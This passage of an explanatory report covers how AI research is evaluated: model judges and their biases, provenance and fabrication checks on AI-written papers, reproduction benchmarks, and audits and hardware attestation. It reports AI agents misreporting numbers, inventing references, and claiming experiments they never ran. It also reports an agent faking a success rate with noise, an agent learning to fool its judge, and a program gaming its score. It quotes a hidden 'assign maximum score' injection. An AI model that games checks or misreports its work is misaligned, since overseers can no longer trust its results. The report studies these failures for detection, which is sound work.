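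Models that do well on other benchmarks can still be poor judges of research proposals. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance on this task, although Baig and colleagues note that both were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents.

One cause of the low scores is that the models often relied on the question when judging proposals, although the rubric they shared with the researchers included an instruction not to focus on how well a proposal answered it. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. Its overall score of 60% implies that it was right on only about four of the other 18 pairs, whose proposals answered the same question. On these 18, the models' explanations relied on the question 42% of the time, compared with 5% on the rest. When Baig and colleagues removed the question from the prompt, the models' accuracy on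 them rose by 17 percentage points.

The comparison with people is not entirely fair because, as a reader pointed out in the LessWrong discussion of *TASTE*, the researchers discussed and revised their scores and the models did not. One of the benchmark's creators agreed that it might be fairer to say that models did worse than pairs of researchers after a discussion. Before the discussions, the researchers agreed only 53% of the time, although that figure includes many close calls that the benchmark leaves out. Another reader worked out that the researchers had spent about ten minutes on each proposal and doubted that this was enough to form a considered opinion.

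The selection of proposals may also have made the test harder for models. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote many more than 135 proposals, and several rounds of selection, mostly by the same model, removed the ones it rated lowest. If models can recognise a bad proposal, this selection removed many of the pairs they would have judged correctly.

### What agreement with experts measures

If experts agree with each other only 77% of the time, even a perfect judge would not score 100% on their labels. Suppose one proposal in each pair really is better, and each researcher independently has the same chance q of picking it. Two researchers agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

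q² + (1 − q)² = 0.77

This gives q ≈ 0.87, so a judge that always picked the better proposal would match the labels 87% of the time. By the same reasoning, a model that matches 60% of the labels picks the better proposal about 64% of the time.

This calculation is valid only if the researchers make their mistakes independently, but all ten came from two organisations and may have had similar training. If they share a mistaken belief about which methods work, they will agree more often without being right more often, and a model that makes the same mistake will score higher than one that doesn't.

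Some disagreements may have no right answer. Baig and colleagues recorded the researchers' discussions and sorted the causes of disagreement. In 17% of cases, one researcher had misread the proposal. In 23%, the researchers disagreed about factual questions that an experiment might settle, such as how well a technique would carry over to new situations. In another 21%, they weighed importance, novelty and practicality differently, and no experiment can show whether a safe, modest project is better than a risky, ambitious one.

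A model's agreement with experts measures whether it could stand in for them. This is useful to a research group that might otherwise ask the experts, but it doesn't show how often either the model or the experts pick the better research.

Other researchers compare a judge model's choices with how papers later fared. *TastyBench* ranks 38 machine learning papers by how quickly they gathered citations in their first 15 months. A judge model compares short descriptions of the papers two at a time, and its choices produce a second ranking to compare with the first. Citations don't depend on a panel's opinion, but papers on fashionable topics or by well-known authors tend to get more of them.

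### Order, wording and authorship

Irrelevant factors, such as the order in which a model judge sees two pieces of work, can change its verdict. In TASTE, swapping the two proposals changed the probability a model gave to one of them by up to 25 percentage points. A judge might give proposal A a 60% chance of being better when A comes first and 40% when it comes second. A single comparison would show a clear preference, but the average is 50%, which is no preference. Even though Baig and colleagues averaged over both orders, models that were more sensitive to order tended to score lower.

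*What Proves You Wrong* (2026) compares research ideas from different models and runs each of its 1,200 comparisons in both orders. The judge may declare a tie. If its verdict depends on the order, the result goes into a separate report and does not count towards the ranking.

Order can also distort a test of the judge itself. Wu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Build a Benchmark That Actually Measures Taste*, collected pairs of good and bad designs that experts had labelled. They measured a position skew of 0.916 before they randomised the sides. If about 92% of the better designs are on the same side, a judge can score about 92% by always choosing that side. Randomising the sides brought the split to almost exactly half and half. The researchers also removed the original filenames, which can hint at a design's source or the right answer.

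Instructions also affect how well models judge proposals. In one of the TASTE experiments, Fable 5 scored 46% without the researchers' rubric and 60% with it. Adding examples of the researchers' past preferences raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 48% to 54% but lowered Claude Opus 5's from 51% to 41%. Some of this is probably noise, but the models' explanations suggest another reason the examples may not have always helped: models often used them to look for simple patterns, such as which techniques a particular researcher liked, instead of judging the proposals more carefully.

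*DesignTaste* (2026) notes that in 2023 Lianmin Zheng and colleagues were already analysing biases related to position, length and self-preference, which is a judge's tendency to rate its own output more highly than it deserves. Lu and colleagues found that strong models were more likely to accept wrong answers from models in their own family, which shows that the problem extends to similar models.

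*What Proves You Wrong* deals with self-preference by hiding which model wrote each proposal and using a judge that does not compete. Hiding names is sensible with any reviewer, given how much a famous name changed human reviewers' verdicts. But it may not be enough, because a judge can favor a familiar style without knowing who wrote the text. A judge that does not compete cannot grade its own work, but it could still favor a competitor from the same model family.

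### Why a large panel can be weak

As with proof checkers, adding judges helps only if they make different mistakes. If nine judges are each right 80% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, the majority is right 98% of the time.

Now suppose that 15% of the work fools all nine judges, perhaps because it contains a confident but false explanation. To be right 80% of the time overall, each judge must be right on about 94% of the rest. The majority is then right on nearly all of the rest but never on the 15%, so its accuracy is 85%, only five points higher than a single judge's.

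Unanimous verdicts are even less reliable in this example. Out of 1,000 pieces of work, all nine judges are wrong on 150 and right on roughly 490. A unanimous verdict is therefore right about 77% of the time (490 out of 640), slightly less often than a single judge. Real judges won't divide the work so neatly into cases that fool everyone and cases that don't, but the example shows why agreement within a panel can be misleading.

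A similar limit applies to panels that average their scores. If the errors of any two judges have correlation r, then averaging n judges reduces the variance of the error only as much as

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent judges would. With r = 0.5, nine judges are worth 1.8 independent ones, and no panel of any size is worth more than two.

TASTE shows how such a shared error can arise. The models tended to prefer whichever proposal answered the question more directly, despite a rubric instruction not to focus on directness. A panel of models with that bias would choose the same wrong proposal, and adding more of them would only make the vote look more decisive. Models from different companies are better than several versions of one model, but they may still share biases. A panel's developers can check for this by having people label some of the work and counting how often the judges are wrong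 on the same items.

### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

If we know how often a judge makes each kind of mistake, we can correct the pass rate it reports. *Sensitivity* is the share of right work that the judge accepts, which is s in the earlier formulas. *Specificity* is the share of wrong work that it rejects, or 1 − f. If the true rate of right work is t, then

observed rate = t × sensitivity + (1 − t) × (1 − specificity)

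because the judge accepts most of the right work and some of the wrong work. Solving for t gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a judge passes 60% of an AI system's answers, with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.70. The true share of correct answers is (0.60 + 0.70 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.70 − 1) = 0.30/0.65, or about 46%. Out of 1,000 answers, the judge passes about 438 of the 462 correct ones and 162 of the 538 wrong ones, for a total of 600.

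The Gaia2 results show how large the correction can be with a real judge. The figures for the model judge alone imply that about 31% of the 450 runs succeeded and that the judge accepted about a third of the failures. Using that judge alone would therefore have given a success rate of about 48%, compared with about 30% for the combined grader.

The corrected rate is only as accurate as the estimates of sensitivity and specificity. If the specificity of 0.70 was estimated from 100 human-labelled wrong answers, the true value could easily be between 0.61 and 0.79. The corrected rate would then be between about 38% and 53%, even if everything else were known exactly. The correction also applies only to the overall rate, so it can't identify which accepted answers are wrong.

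A worse problem arises when people apply error rates measured on one model's work to another's. Suppose a second model is also right 46% of the time, but the judge rejects only half of its wrong answers instead of 70%, because they are more convincing or because the model belongs to the same family as the judge. The judge then passes 71% of the second model's answers, and correcting this with the old specificity gives an estimated accuracy of 63%. The second model appears to be 17 percentage points better than the first, although the two are equally accurate.

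Comparing models is one of the main uses of a judge, so this can easily produce a wrong ranking. Training has a similar effect. The agent in the Gaia2 experiments learned to write messages that the judge wrongly accepted, so a measurement taken before training would have overstated the judge's specificity afterwards. The remedy is to have people label fresh samples of each model's own work, much as Gupta and Joshi recommend for training. This takes more human time, though people still need to label only a sample.

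### Cost, coverage and consistency

Human reviews take a lot of time. The TASTE researchers spent about 90 hours in total scoring and discussing proposals, which produced 92 usable pairs, or roughly one per hour of expert time. *What Proves You Wrong* needed 2,400 judgements. A person who spent ten minutes on each would need 400 hours, or about ten working weeks, and would have to start again when a new model came out.

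A model judge can also read everything, while people who are short of time can read only a sample. Suppose one answer in a set of 1,000 contains a dangerous instruction. A person who reads 100 of the answers will probably miss it, but a judge that reads all 1,000 and catches such instructions 80% of the time will probably find it. However, people must also review the judge's false alarms.

Model judges are also more consistent than people in some ways. They don't get tired, and researchers can use the same version and instructions for every piece of work. *What Proves You Wrong* uses one fixed judge for each version of the benchmark, so a change in a model's score cannot come from a change of judge. Agreement between people can be low, as it was between the TASTE researchers before their discussions. But a consistent judge can make the same mistake every time, in which case repeating the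 review does not help.

Model judges can match people when the question is narrow and a good reference answer exists. Gaia2's combined grader agreed with the human labels on 98% of runs when it used Llama 3.3 70B, and on 96% when it used either Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude Sonnet 3.7. The researchers had adjusted the prompts only for Llama. With the other two models, the grader accepted 89% of successful runs, compared with 95% for Llama, but 98% of the runs it accepted were still correct.

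## Checking the numbers and sources in research papers

The best grader for Gaia2 used code to check exact details and a model only to compare short texts. People can check an empirical research paper in much the same way, because it contains many small claims that a program can test.

Suppose a paper reports that 20 volunteers gave a new summarising tool an average rating of 3.47 out of 5, and that this beats the tool in Smith (2021). A program can check whether Smith (2021) exists, whether 20 whole-number ratings can average 3.47, whether that average matches the file of ratings, and whether the analysis code still runs and gives the same answer. A reviewer still has to judge whether the ratings measure how good the summaries are, whether something other than the tool explains the difference, and whether anyone needs a better summariser, because no program can settle these questions.

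### Looking up the references

In *ScientistOne*, Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues (2026) audited 75 papers by five AI research systems, including their own. Software searched several scholarly databases for each bibliography entry by title and identifier. A language model then compared the entry with the records to catch problems such as a real identifier attached to an invented description. People checked every flagged entry.

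DeepScientist invented 42 of its 201 references (21%), and AI-Researcher invented 21 of 222 (9%). Both systems wrote references from the model's memory. ScientistOne and Sakana's AI Scientist-v2 took theirs from database searches and had no invented ones. The fifth system, AutoResearchClaw, had three flagged entries, all for the same real paper about training neural networks, listed under the informal title "SGD with Momentum". Calling that reference invented is debatable, so even a lookup needs a rule for titles that don't match exactly.

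A real reference may also fail to support the sentence that cites it. A person or a model has to read the cited passage and judge whether it supports the sentence, so the result is an attestation. *ScientistCrew* (2026) describes a paper-writing system in which code makes every check that needs no judgement, and model auditors decide whether a source supports a sentence. The system uses about ninety times as many output tokens as a single writing agent, and most of the evidence that it works comes from small tests, such as one on a single paper with eleven planted errors.

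### Possible and impossible numbers

Simple arithmetic can expose some errors. Twenty whole-number ratings add up to a whole number, so their average must be a multiple of 0.05. A total of 69 gives 3.45 and a total of 70 gives 3.50, so the average of 3.47 in the example is impossible. Psychologists call this the GRIM test. It works best on small samples, because with 100 ratings every average with two decimal places is possible.

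Another tool, statcheck, recalculates p-values from the test statistics printed beside them. (A p-value is the chance of a result at least this extreme if there were no real effect.) If a paper reports z = 1.80 and p = 0.04, the numbers don't match, because the usual two-sided p-value for that z is 0.07. The authors may have made a mistake, or they may have used a one-sided test, which gives 0.04, without saying so. Statcheck can find the mismatch, but somebody has to ask the authors which explanation is right.

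In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) cite a 2016 study in which statcheck recalculated some 250,000 p-values, and about half of the papers turned out to have one or more that didn't match. They regard such errors in human-written papers as mostly inadvertent.

Both tests only compare a paper's numbers with each other, so a made-up average of 3.45 would pass in the example.

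### Papers that come with their files

Checking whether a number is real requires the files behind the paper, which readers seldom have. *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) provides these files for 135 papers by AI agents. Ten scientists, nearly all with ties to US national laboratories, proposed 15 unpublished follow-ups to their own papers and set the conditions a good follow-up would have to meet. Nine agents each attempted all 15. GPT-6 Astra graded each submission four times, using rubrics based on the scientists' conditions.

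No submission met all the conditions, and 114 of the 135 failed the rubric's integrity section. The judge found that 90 submissions had a mismatch between the paper and its code, 85 had numbers that contradicted the records, and 68 included claims of work that nobody had done.

In one case, Claude Fable 5 wrote a program to check that all its planned experiments had finished. The program took its list of experiments from the script that launched them, and that script had left four out. As a result, the program reported that 41 of 41 runs were complete and did not detect the omission.

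The exact failure rate depends on the judge. Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 of the submissions with the same rubrics, and it passed 12 on integrity, whereas GPT-6 Astra had passed 6. Nobody has worked out which judge's grades are closer to a human expert's.

### Real numbers from the wrong run

People often describe failures like these as fabrication. Alfaqeeh and colleagues wanted to know whether the agents had made up the numbers or had taken real numbers from the wrong place. They sampled 256 numbers from 18 of the submissions and searched the agents' files for the source of each. Of these, 45 turned out to be settings or extraction errors. The other 211 were reported results:

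| Label | Meaning | Results |
|---|---|---|
| Traceable | A file gives this value for the quantity described | 158 |
| Wrong source | The value exists, but for another experiment, metric or run | 47 |
| Not found | No file supports the value | 6 |

So 47 of the 53 unsupported numbers (89%) were real but in the wrong place. The sample overrepresented easily traced numbers, and adjusting for this lowers the share to 81%. The adjusted figures also imply that about a quarter to a third of all the results in these papers lacked support.

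Some papers reported a standard deviation as an average, or one run's result as the average of three. One credited the new method with a competing method's score. Another reported that a quantum circuit needed 1.57 times as many operations of a certain kind, but the only matching value in the logs was the time a step had taken, 1.57 seconds. The six numbers without a source were not necessarily invented, since an agent may have calculated a value and never saved it.

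The finding applies only to numbers. If an agent reports a real result but also describes an experiment it never ran, tracing the numbers would not reveal the false claim.

### Tracing a number, step by step

Searching the files for the reported number is not enough, because a number from the wrong run is in the files too. In the two samples that Alfaqeeh and colleagues labelled, a simple search accepted between 87% and 95% of the unsupported numbers. They therefore wrote a checker that also looks at what each number is supposed to measure. It uses no language model and gives the same verdict every time:

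1. It extracts each number that has a decimal point, percent sign or exponent, along with the words around it. For a number in a table, these are the row label, the column header and the caption.
2. It collects every number in the result files that programs wrote, together with its label. It ignores the paper, the code and the agent's notes, since a number in an agent's prose is not evidence that an experiment produced it.
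3. It finds the entries that round to the reported number.
4. It scores each match by how many words the paper's description shares with the entry's label.
5. It repeats the search with ten false values close to the reported one. For 0.4583, these run from 0.4573 to 0.4593.

The score in step 4 is

shared words / √(words in either text × words in the paper's description)

If the paper's description has nine words, the label has six and they share four, there are eleven different words. The score is then 4/√(11 × 9), or about 0.40. The checker certifies a number only if its best score is at least 0.12 and higher than the best score of every false value. Without the second condition, a wrong number could pass because it happened to match something with a similar label.

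One paper reported that an entropy rose to 0.8749 bits. The checker found 0.87487 in a file under the label `half_chain_entropy_bits`, with a score of 0.38, and certified the number because no false value scored as high. Another reported result in the sample, 0.1000, appeared 24 times in the agent's files, but the best match was a configuration setting with a score of 0.11, so the checker did not certify it. People who labelled the two numbers without seeing these verdicts called the first traceable and the second a number from the wrong source.

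The checker certified 85 of the 211 results, and 78 of those (92%) were traceable. On papers that the researchers had set aside until the rules were final, it was correct on 27 of 29. It certifies only about 23% of the results in a typical paper. The checker establishes only where a number came from, so a certified number can still come from a badly designed experiment.

### Why an uncertified number is undecided

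Most of the numbers that the checker failed to certify were traceable. The adjusted share was 57% in one sample and 72% in the other. If the checker certified 230 of 1,000 reported results, about 440 of the other 770 would also be traceable at the lower rate. Rejecting everything uncertified would discard those 440 results to remove about 330 unsupported ones.

The checker fails to certify some correct numbers. When a sentence reports several results, many of its words are unrelated to the one being checked, which lowers the score. In a dense table of similar results, false values may match as well as the true one. Sometimes a vague log line scores higher than the right entry. A person should therefore check any uncertified number against the files.

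A language model can help with the undecided cases. Alfaqeeh and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5.5 the same evidence the human labellers saw. The model recognised 95% of the traceable numbers, but it accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported ones, while the checker accepted 7.

The researchers also ran the checker on 99 of the submissions. It certified 76% of the results in GPT-6 Astra's papers (based on only four papers) and 63% in GPT-5.6 Sol's, but only 8–17% in the other seven agents' papers. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 14%, although the model judge had rated its integrity almost as highly as GPT-5.6 Sol's. The judge checked only two or three numbers per paper, so the researchers guess that Opus 5.5 reported its main results carefully and the rest less so.

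They think agents could avoid most wrong-source errors by copying values into the paper automatically from labelled result files.

### Comparing the paper with the code

Tracing a number to the program that produced it doesn't show whether the program does what the paper describes. One paper submitted to Agents4Science, a 2025 conference for research with AI as the main author, reported a success rate of 85.5%, which it defined as the share of attempts that reached a goal. But the code generated this number by adding random noise to a fixed rate of 0.85, without counting any attempts. The provenance checker could have certified the number if the script had saved it under a sensible label.

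In *FABSCORE*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues found this case with a method that reads and runs the paper's code. An AI coding agent first lists the numerical results and figures in a paper. It then compares the paper with the code and any saved logs, and runs the experiments to check the claims this doesn't settle. Finally, it labels each claim as verified, unverifiable or fabricated, with separate fabrication labels for mismatches in the data, the experiment and the reported result.

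The method was used to check 6,978 claims in 144 AI-generated papers. Half of the claims were verified, 28.8% were unverifiable and 21.2% were fabricated. The fabrication rate ranged from 0.4% to 53.6% depending on the source of the papers, so the overall rate depends heavily on which papers were sampled. Of the 54 conference submissions, 70% contained at least one fabrication, as did 59% of those the conference had accepted.

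"Fabrication" here covers any mismatch between the paper and the code or results, including wrong formulas and ordinary bugs. In about 45% of the experiment fabrications, simulated or fixed values replaced part of the experiment. But when a reported result didn't match, it usually conflicted with the saved logs, and some of those cases may be the kind of mix-up that Alfaqeeh and colleagues found.

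When the method reports a fabrication, it is usually right. Six AI researchers reviewed its findings on 30 papers and confirmed 142 of 144, or 98.6%. Nobody has measured how many fabrications it misses, but it's probably a lot. With a different coding agent, OpenAI's Codex, the same method made more false reports of fabrication on those 30 papers but also found 270 fabrications that people confirmed, nearly twice as many.

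### What AI reviewers missed

The conference had also used AI reviewers, so Chen and colleagues checked whether the AI reviews mentioned the same problems. The method found 1,027 fabricated claims in 38 papers. The AI reviewers had raised concerns about 142 of these claims and missed the other 86%. They missed 90% of the experiment fabrications.

The comparison was uneven, because the reviewers worked mainly from the text of the paper. Of the 49 reviews that caught something, 63% noticed a contradiction within the paper and only 4% noticed a mismatch with the code. A careful human referee who read only the paper would have missed the fake success rate too. The count of 1,027 may also be higher than the number of separate failures, since one fake script can fill a whole table. A language model decided whether each review had covered each claim, so the 86% figure also has some error.

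### The ScientistOne audit

Meng and colleagues checked papers written by five systems. Each system wrote 15 papers on five problems in computer systems, such as finding the cheapest way to move data between cloud regions. Meng and colleagues made four checks. They looked up the references, and they reran each system's code and compared the score with the one in the paper. They also used majority votes from two panels of language model runs, one to determine whether the code broke the rules of the task and the other to determine whether the paper described what the code did.

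| System | Scores that matched | Papers breaking task rules | Invented references | Papers matching their code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Scientist-v2 | 5 of 12 | 10 of 15 | 0 of 159 | 5 of 15 |
| AutoResearchClaw | 5 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 3 of 196 | 3 of 15 |
| DeepScientist | 11 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 42 of 201 | 5 of 15 |
| AI-Researcher | 9 of 12 | 1 of 15 | 21 of 222 | 12 of 15 |
| ScientistOne | 12 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 337 | 14 of 15 |

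In the most extreme case, a paper by AutoResearchClaw reported a score of 1,538,006.69 on a metric that runs from 0 to 1. The system had calculated a different quantity, a sum of squared lengths, and presented it as the benchmark score. The paper compared this with a baseline of 1,537,927.99 and drew sensible conclusions from the difference, so a reader who didn't know the metric would have noticed nothing wrong. A one-line check that the score was between 0 and 1 would have caught the error. The submitted code crashed when the auditors ran it.

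AI Scientist-v2 made a subtler version of the same mistake. One of its papers reported a score of 25.39, but the submitted code had scored 22.79. The higher number came from another version of the program that the system had tried.

A paper can report a score that matches the rerun and still be wrong elsewhere. Another paper by AutoResearchClaw reported a score within about 3% of the rerun's score. It credited the score to an algorithm with a fast way of estimating costs and a special encoding of conflicts, but the code contained neither. Some of AutoResearchClaw's other programs failed the rerun because the package was missing helper files, so a mismatch doesn't always mean that a claim is false.

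The comparison in the table favors ScientistOne somewhat. Meng and colleagues designed it to meet the standard the audit tests, and they had to adapt the other four systems to tasks those systems were not built for. They say this mismatch caused most of AI Scientist-v2's rule violations. The model panels also missed problems. One ScientistOne program rearranged the columns of a table in a way that raised its score without doing the task properly, but only one of five judge runs flagged this, so the paper counts as clean. Meng and colleagues report this case and expect the true failure rates to be higher for every system.

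Even rerunning the evaluators took some judgement. Scores on these tasks vary from run to run, so the auditors ran each evaluator five times and allowed a margin based on the spread. They left out one of the five problems because its score includes running time, which depends on the hardware.

### Reproducing published papers

Rerunning a paper's code on its original data can expose a misreported result, but it repeats any bug in the code. Rebuilding the experiment from the written description is a harder test because it also shows whether the paper contains enough detail. Replication goes further and collects new data. Recent benchmarks test how well AI agents can rerun code and rebuild experiments. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) sorts these benchmarks by whether they check that the code runs, that the output matches, or that the work passes a rubric.

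CORE-Bench covers the simplest case. The agent gets a paper's code and data, has to get the code running, and answers questions about the results. A program then compares its answers with an answer key. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) report errors in 15 of the original tasks and shortcuts in 20. In some of the tasks with shortcuts, the agent could read the answer from a saved file without running anything. The flaws were hard to spot until agents became good enough to encounter them. On a corrected version with 39 tasks, the best agent answered everything correctly, and the next four each scored 97.4%.

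Agents also help people reproduce results. Nadgir and colleagues ran a small randomised experiment with 20 papers, in which people working with an agent took less than half as long as people working alone. The true difference is probably larger, because a fifth of those working alone ran out of time.

The tasks in *PAPERBENCHX* (Wu, Tu and colleagues, 2026) are much harder. The agent gets a paper from a field such as chemistry, photonics or robotics and has to rebuild a key experiment in that field's specialist software. To grade the work, the evaluators delete all the agent's outputs and rerun its code from the beginning in a fresh environment without internet access. Only files from this rerun count as evidence. Fixed checks cover units, file formats and numerical tolerances, and GPT-5.6 Sol judges the rest with a hidden rubric.

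GPT-6 Astra had the highest average score, 59%, but it fully reproduced (scored more than 90% on) only 13 of the 93 experiments. Seventy-one of the experiments were not fully reproduced by any of the ten agents. The agents were better at building and running simulations (about 62% of the marks for each) than at showing that the results supported the paper's claim (43%). On one task about coupling light into a chip, GPT-6 Astra got full marks for running the simulation but 42% for the validity of its results.

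The top two averages were within a point of each other, so their order may depend on the judge. GPT-5.6 Sol graded its own work and the work of GPT-6 Astra, a model from the same company.

| Benchmark | What the agent does | How it is graded | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORE-Bench v1.1 | Reruns released code | Answer key | 100% of 39 tasks |
| PaperBenchX | Rebuilds an experiment from the paper | Rerun, fixed checks, and a model judge with a rubric | 14% of 93 tasks |
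| Into the Unknown | Carries out a new study | Model judge with a rubric | 0% of 15 tasks |

Other benchmarks cover particular fields. In PaperBench, agents replicate machine learning papers and are graded against a rubric developed with the papers' authors. In REPRO-Bench, which *PaperRepro* (2026) uses, agents rate the reproducibility of 112 social science papers on a scale from 1 to 4. In *PRBench* (2026), some agents asked to reproduce physics papers produced plausible output without doing the computation. PaperBenchX guards against this by counting only results that the rerun regenerated.

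### When a check becomes a target

Submissions are growing too fast for reviewers to keep up, and many researchers want AI systems to screen papers for signs of quality. In *Stop Treating Metascientific Heuristics as Quality Filters in AI Review*, Hullman (2026) accepts *integrity filtering*, her term for checks for fake citations, plagiarism and results that the paper's own code can't reproduce. These checks catch basic problems, but a paper that passes may still be bad science. She objects to *epistemic filtering*, where an automated system ranks or rejects papers using supposed signs of good science, such as whether the authors registered their analysis in advance.

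When people are rewarded for something measurable, they put less effort into what isn't measured. Researchers who know that a system favours preregistered studies may choose questions that are easy to specify in advance and avoid exploratory work. Hullman reviewed 23 recent papers on AI and the evaluation of science. In her view, the papers often show that a program can detect a sign of quality and then assume that the sign is reliable.

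Replication is one of her examples. A false result can replicate every time if, say, the answers to a machine learning test leaked into the training data, and a real improvement can fail to replicate because the test is too small. She makes a similar point about *multiverse analysis*, in which researchers analyse the same data in every reasonable way and report how often the result holds up. A result that holds in 80% of the analyses doesn't necessarily have an 80% chance of being true, because someone chose which analyses to include, and they may all share the same flaw.

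Hullman disputes the common reply that human reviewers will decide how much weight to give each warning. She argues that people tend to rely too much on such warnings, especially when they are short of time. If the designers can't say what a warning means for the decision, an ordinary reviewer is unlikely to know. Joachim Baumann and colleagues found that authors could game existing AI reviewers by having an AI system rewrite the paper. They go further than Hullman and want to stop AI-generated reviews until tests show that authors can't game them. Hullman thinks this condition is impossible to meet, because any system that judges quality by measurable signs can be gamed.

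Her objection is weaker for provenance checks, as her own distinction suggests. The easiest way to pass one is to save results under clear labels and copy them accurately, which readers want anyway. But these checks can also distort behaviour. Chen and colleagues suggest using fabrication rates as a training reward. Their method labels a claim unverifiable if it can't find the code, so a model could lower its fabrication rate by leaving the code out. Meng and colleagues found that some of ScientistOne's weaker papers made exaggerated claims such as "near-optimal". Its claim checker often missed these because there was no number to compare.

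Hullman proposes that anyone who builds a screening tool should state what it detects, what that is supposed to reveal, which decision it should inform and how it could mislead. She tried this with a statistical model based on psychology studies. Knowing whether a result was statistically significant, or whether it had replicated, helped to judge how strong the effect was compared with the noise, but not whether the effect went in the direction the study reported.

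## Evaluation results that outsiders cannot rerun

Anyone who has a paper's code and data can run the analysis again. Outsiders can rarely do this with the results that AI companies announce, because something essential is private, so they have to trust whoever reports the result. A company may keep a model's *weights*, the numbers that determine how it behaves, private to protect its business. Benchmark makers may hide the questions to keep them out of training data. If a result shows how to do something dangerous, the method may be secret too.

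How much readers have to take on trust depends on who ran the test and what they could see:

| Evidence | What readers still have to trust |
|---|---|
| The developer's own report | The developer's tests, honesty and choice of what to publish |
| A test by outsiders with limited access | The evaluators, and that they tested the version that matters |
| An audit with inside access | The auditor, and that the company showed the auditor everything relevant |
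| Hardware attestation | The maker of the processor, and whoever approved the program |
| Zero-knowledge proof | The proof software, and the program whose run it covers |

### A company's own word

In September 2026, OpenAI said that its Astra model had reached a "critical" cybersecurity threshold and that only trusted testers would have access to its most powerful cybersecurity abilities at first. The announcement also advertised the model, since a model has to be very capable to be that dangerous, so it is less convincing than a purely unflattering admission would be. According to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public. They wanted to convince investors that they were growing fast and governments that their models' risks were acceptable.

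A report can mislead even if every number in it is true. Suppose a model gets 70% of questions right on average, and its developer tests it ten times, each time on 100 new questions. The best of the ten scores will typically be about 77%. If the developer publishes only that score, the report overstates the model's accuracy by about seven points, and readers can't detect this without knowing about the other nine runs.

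### Outside evaluators and auditors

Bloomberg Law's *Rivals OpenAI, Anthropic Team Up for Research on AI Model Safety* (2025) reports that the two companies tested each other's publicly available models for safety problems in the summer of 2025. The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests* adds that Anthropic found OpenAI's o3 better aligned than its own models, but GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 more vulnerable in simulated abuse tests. Anthropic had little to gain from praising a rival, so its verdict on o3 is more convincing than the same verdict from OpenAI would have been. But the companies tested each other's models only after the decision to release them had been made.

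An auditor with inside access can examine unreleased models and internal records. On 29 September 2026, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with President Trump. Reuters reported in December that six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors.

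Internal controls are a company's rules and procedures, such as who has to approve a release. If the auditors work from the new standards, they will mainly vouch that each company has suitable procedures and follows them. A company could pass such an audit and still release a dangerous model if the safety test in its procedures misses the danger.

Brundage and colleagues (2026) grade audits by how much assurance they give in *Frontier AI Auditing*. Their four "AI Assurance Levels" range from time-limited audits of particular systems to continuous verification that should work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. An auditor who has to allow for deception can't rely on documents the company selected, and needs to collect records or run tests directly. Continuous checking also matters because a company may change its model after the auditor leaves.

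Auditors who see trade secrets normally have to promise not to reveal them, so they may learn a great deal but publish only a short conclusion. A company that hires its own auditor can also hire a different one next year, which gives the auditor a reason to be lenient. Companies could weaken this incentive by paying into a common fund and letting someone else assign the auditors. Rival companies that test each other may not need a fee, but they have commercial reasons to be harsh, or to be lenient in the hope of the same treatment.

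### Hardware attestation, step by step

*Hardware attestation* lets outsiders rely less on an auditor's word, because a processor signs a report of which program and data it loaded. Bicakci (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, designs such a system for a public agency that uses a language model to help score grant applications. Applicants who could read the scoring rubric could tailor their proposals to the model, but if the rubric is secret, a rejected applicant can't tell whether the agency used the one it had adopted.

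The model runs in a *trusted execution environment*, a protected area of the processor with encrypted memory. Even the operating system and the company that owns the machine should be unable to read or change what happens inside. An evaluation goes as follows:

1. When the agency adopts its policy, it publishes a signed *manifest* with hashes of the approved model, rubric, prompt template and the software that runs the model. The hashes identify these files without revealing them. A public log records the manifest, so the agency can't quietly change it later.
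2. When an application arrives, software hashes the original file. It then strips out hidden text, which might contain instructions to the model such as "assign maximum score", and hashes the cleaned version. It also records anything suspicious.
3. The processor *measures* what it has loaded into the protected area, by computing a hash from the software, model, rubric, prompt and settings.
4. The processor signs the measurement with a key that the manufacturer has certified. The signature also covers the time and a fresh random number from the verifier, so nobody can pass off an old report as new.
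5. An outside verifier checks the signature and compares the measurement with the manifest. If anyone had changed a word of the rubric, the two would not match.
6. The model scores the application. Before the scores leave the protected area, software inside it signs them together with the hashes of the application. Anyone who later altered a score would invalidate the signature.

A human panel then makes the funding decision. If an applicant appeals, the appeal board can confirm which model and rubric produced the scores and that the model's input came from the submitted file.

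None of this establishes that the scores are fair or correct. Bicakci notes that a badly trained model will produce bad evaluations with valid signatures, and that a rubric that favours a certain style of proposal will still favour it. The manifest has the same weakness, since it shows only that somebody approved these files. Bicakci sees a conflict of interest if the agency maintains its own manifest, and would prefer a regulator or standards body to do it.

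The trusted base also includes the manufacturer's keys, the processor's built-in software and the verification service. The software that cleans the applications runs outside the protected area, so an appeal board has to trust its records or repeat the cleaning. Bicakci presents a design rather than a tested system and advises agencies to measure the extra running costs themselves.

The same approach can work for tests of AI models. Bicakci credits the idea of running safety benchmarks in a protected area to Schnabl and colleagues, who proposed "attestable audits" in 2025. A reader could then confirm that a model with one hash scored 77% on a test set with another hash, without seeing the model or the test set. But the developer in the earlier example could still run the test ten times and publish the best result with a valid signature. To prevent this, the developer would have to register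 every run before seeing the score.

Users also need to know that the model they get is the one the evaluators tested, and attestation can help with this too. Bicakci cites a service on Microsoft's Azure that runs a language model in a protected area, with a public policy listing the approved versions of the model, its software and its instructions.

### Proving a result without showing the inputs

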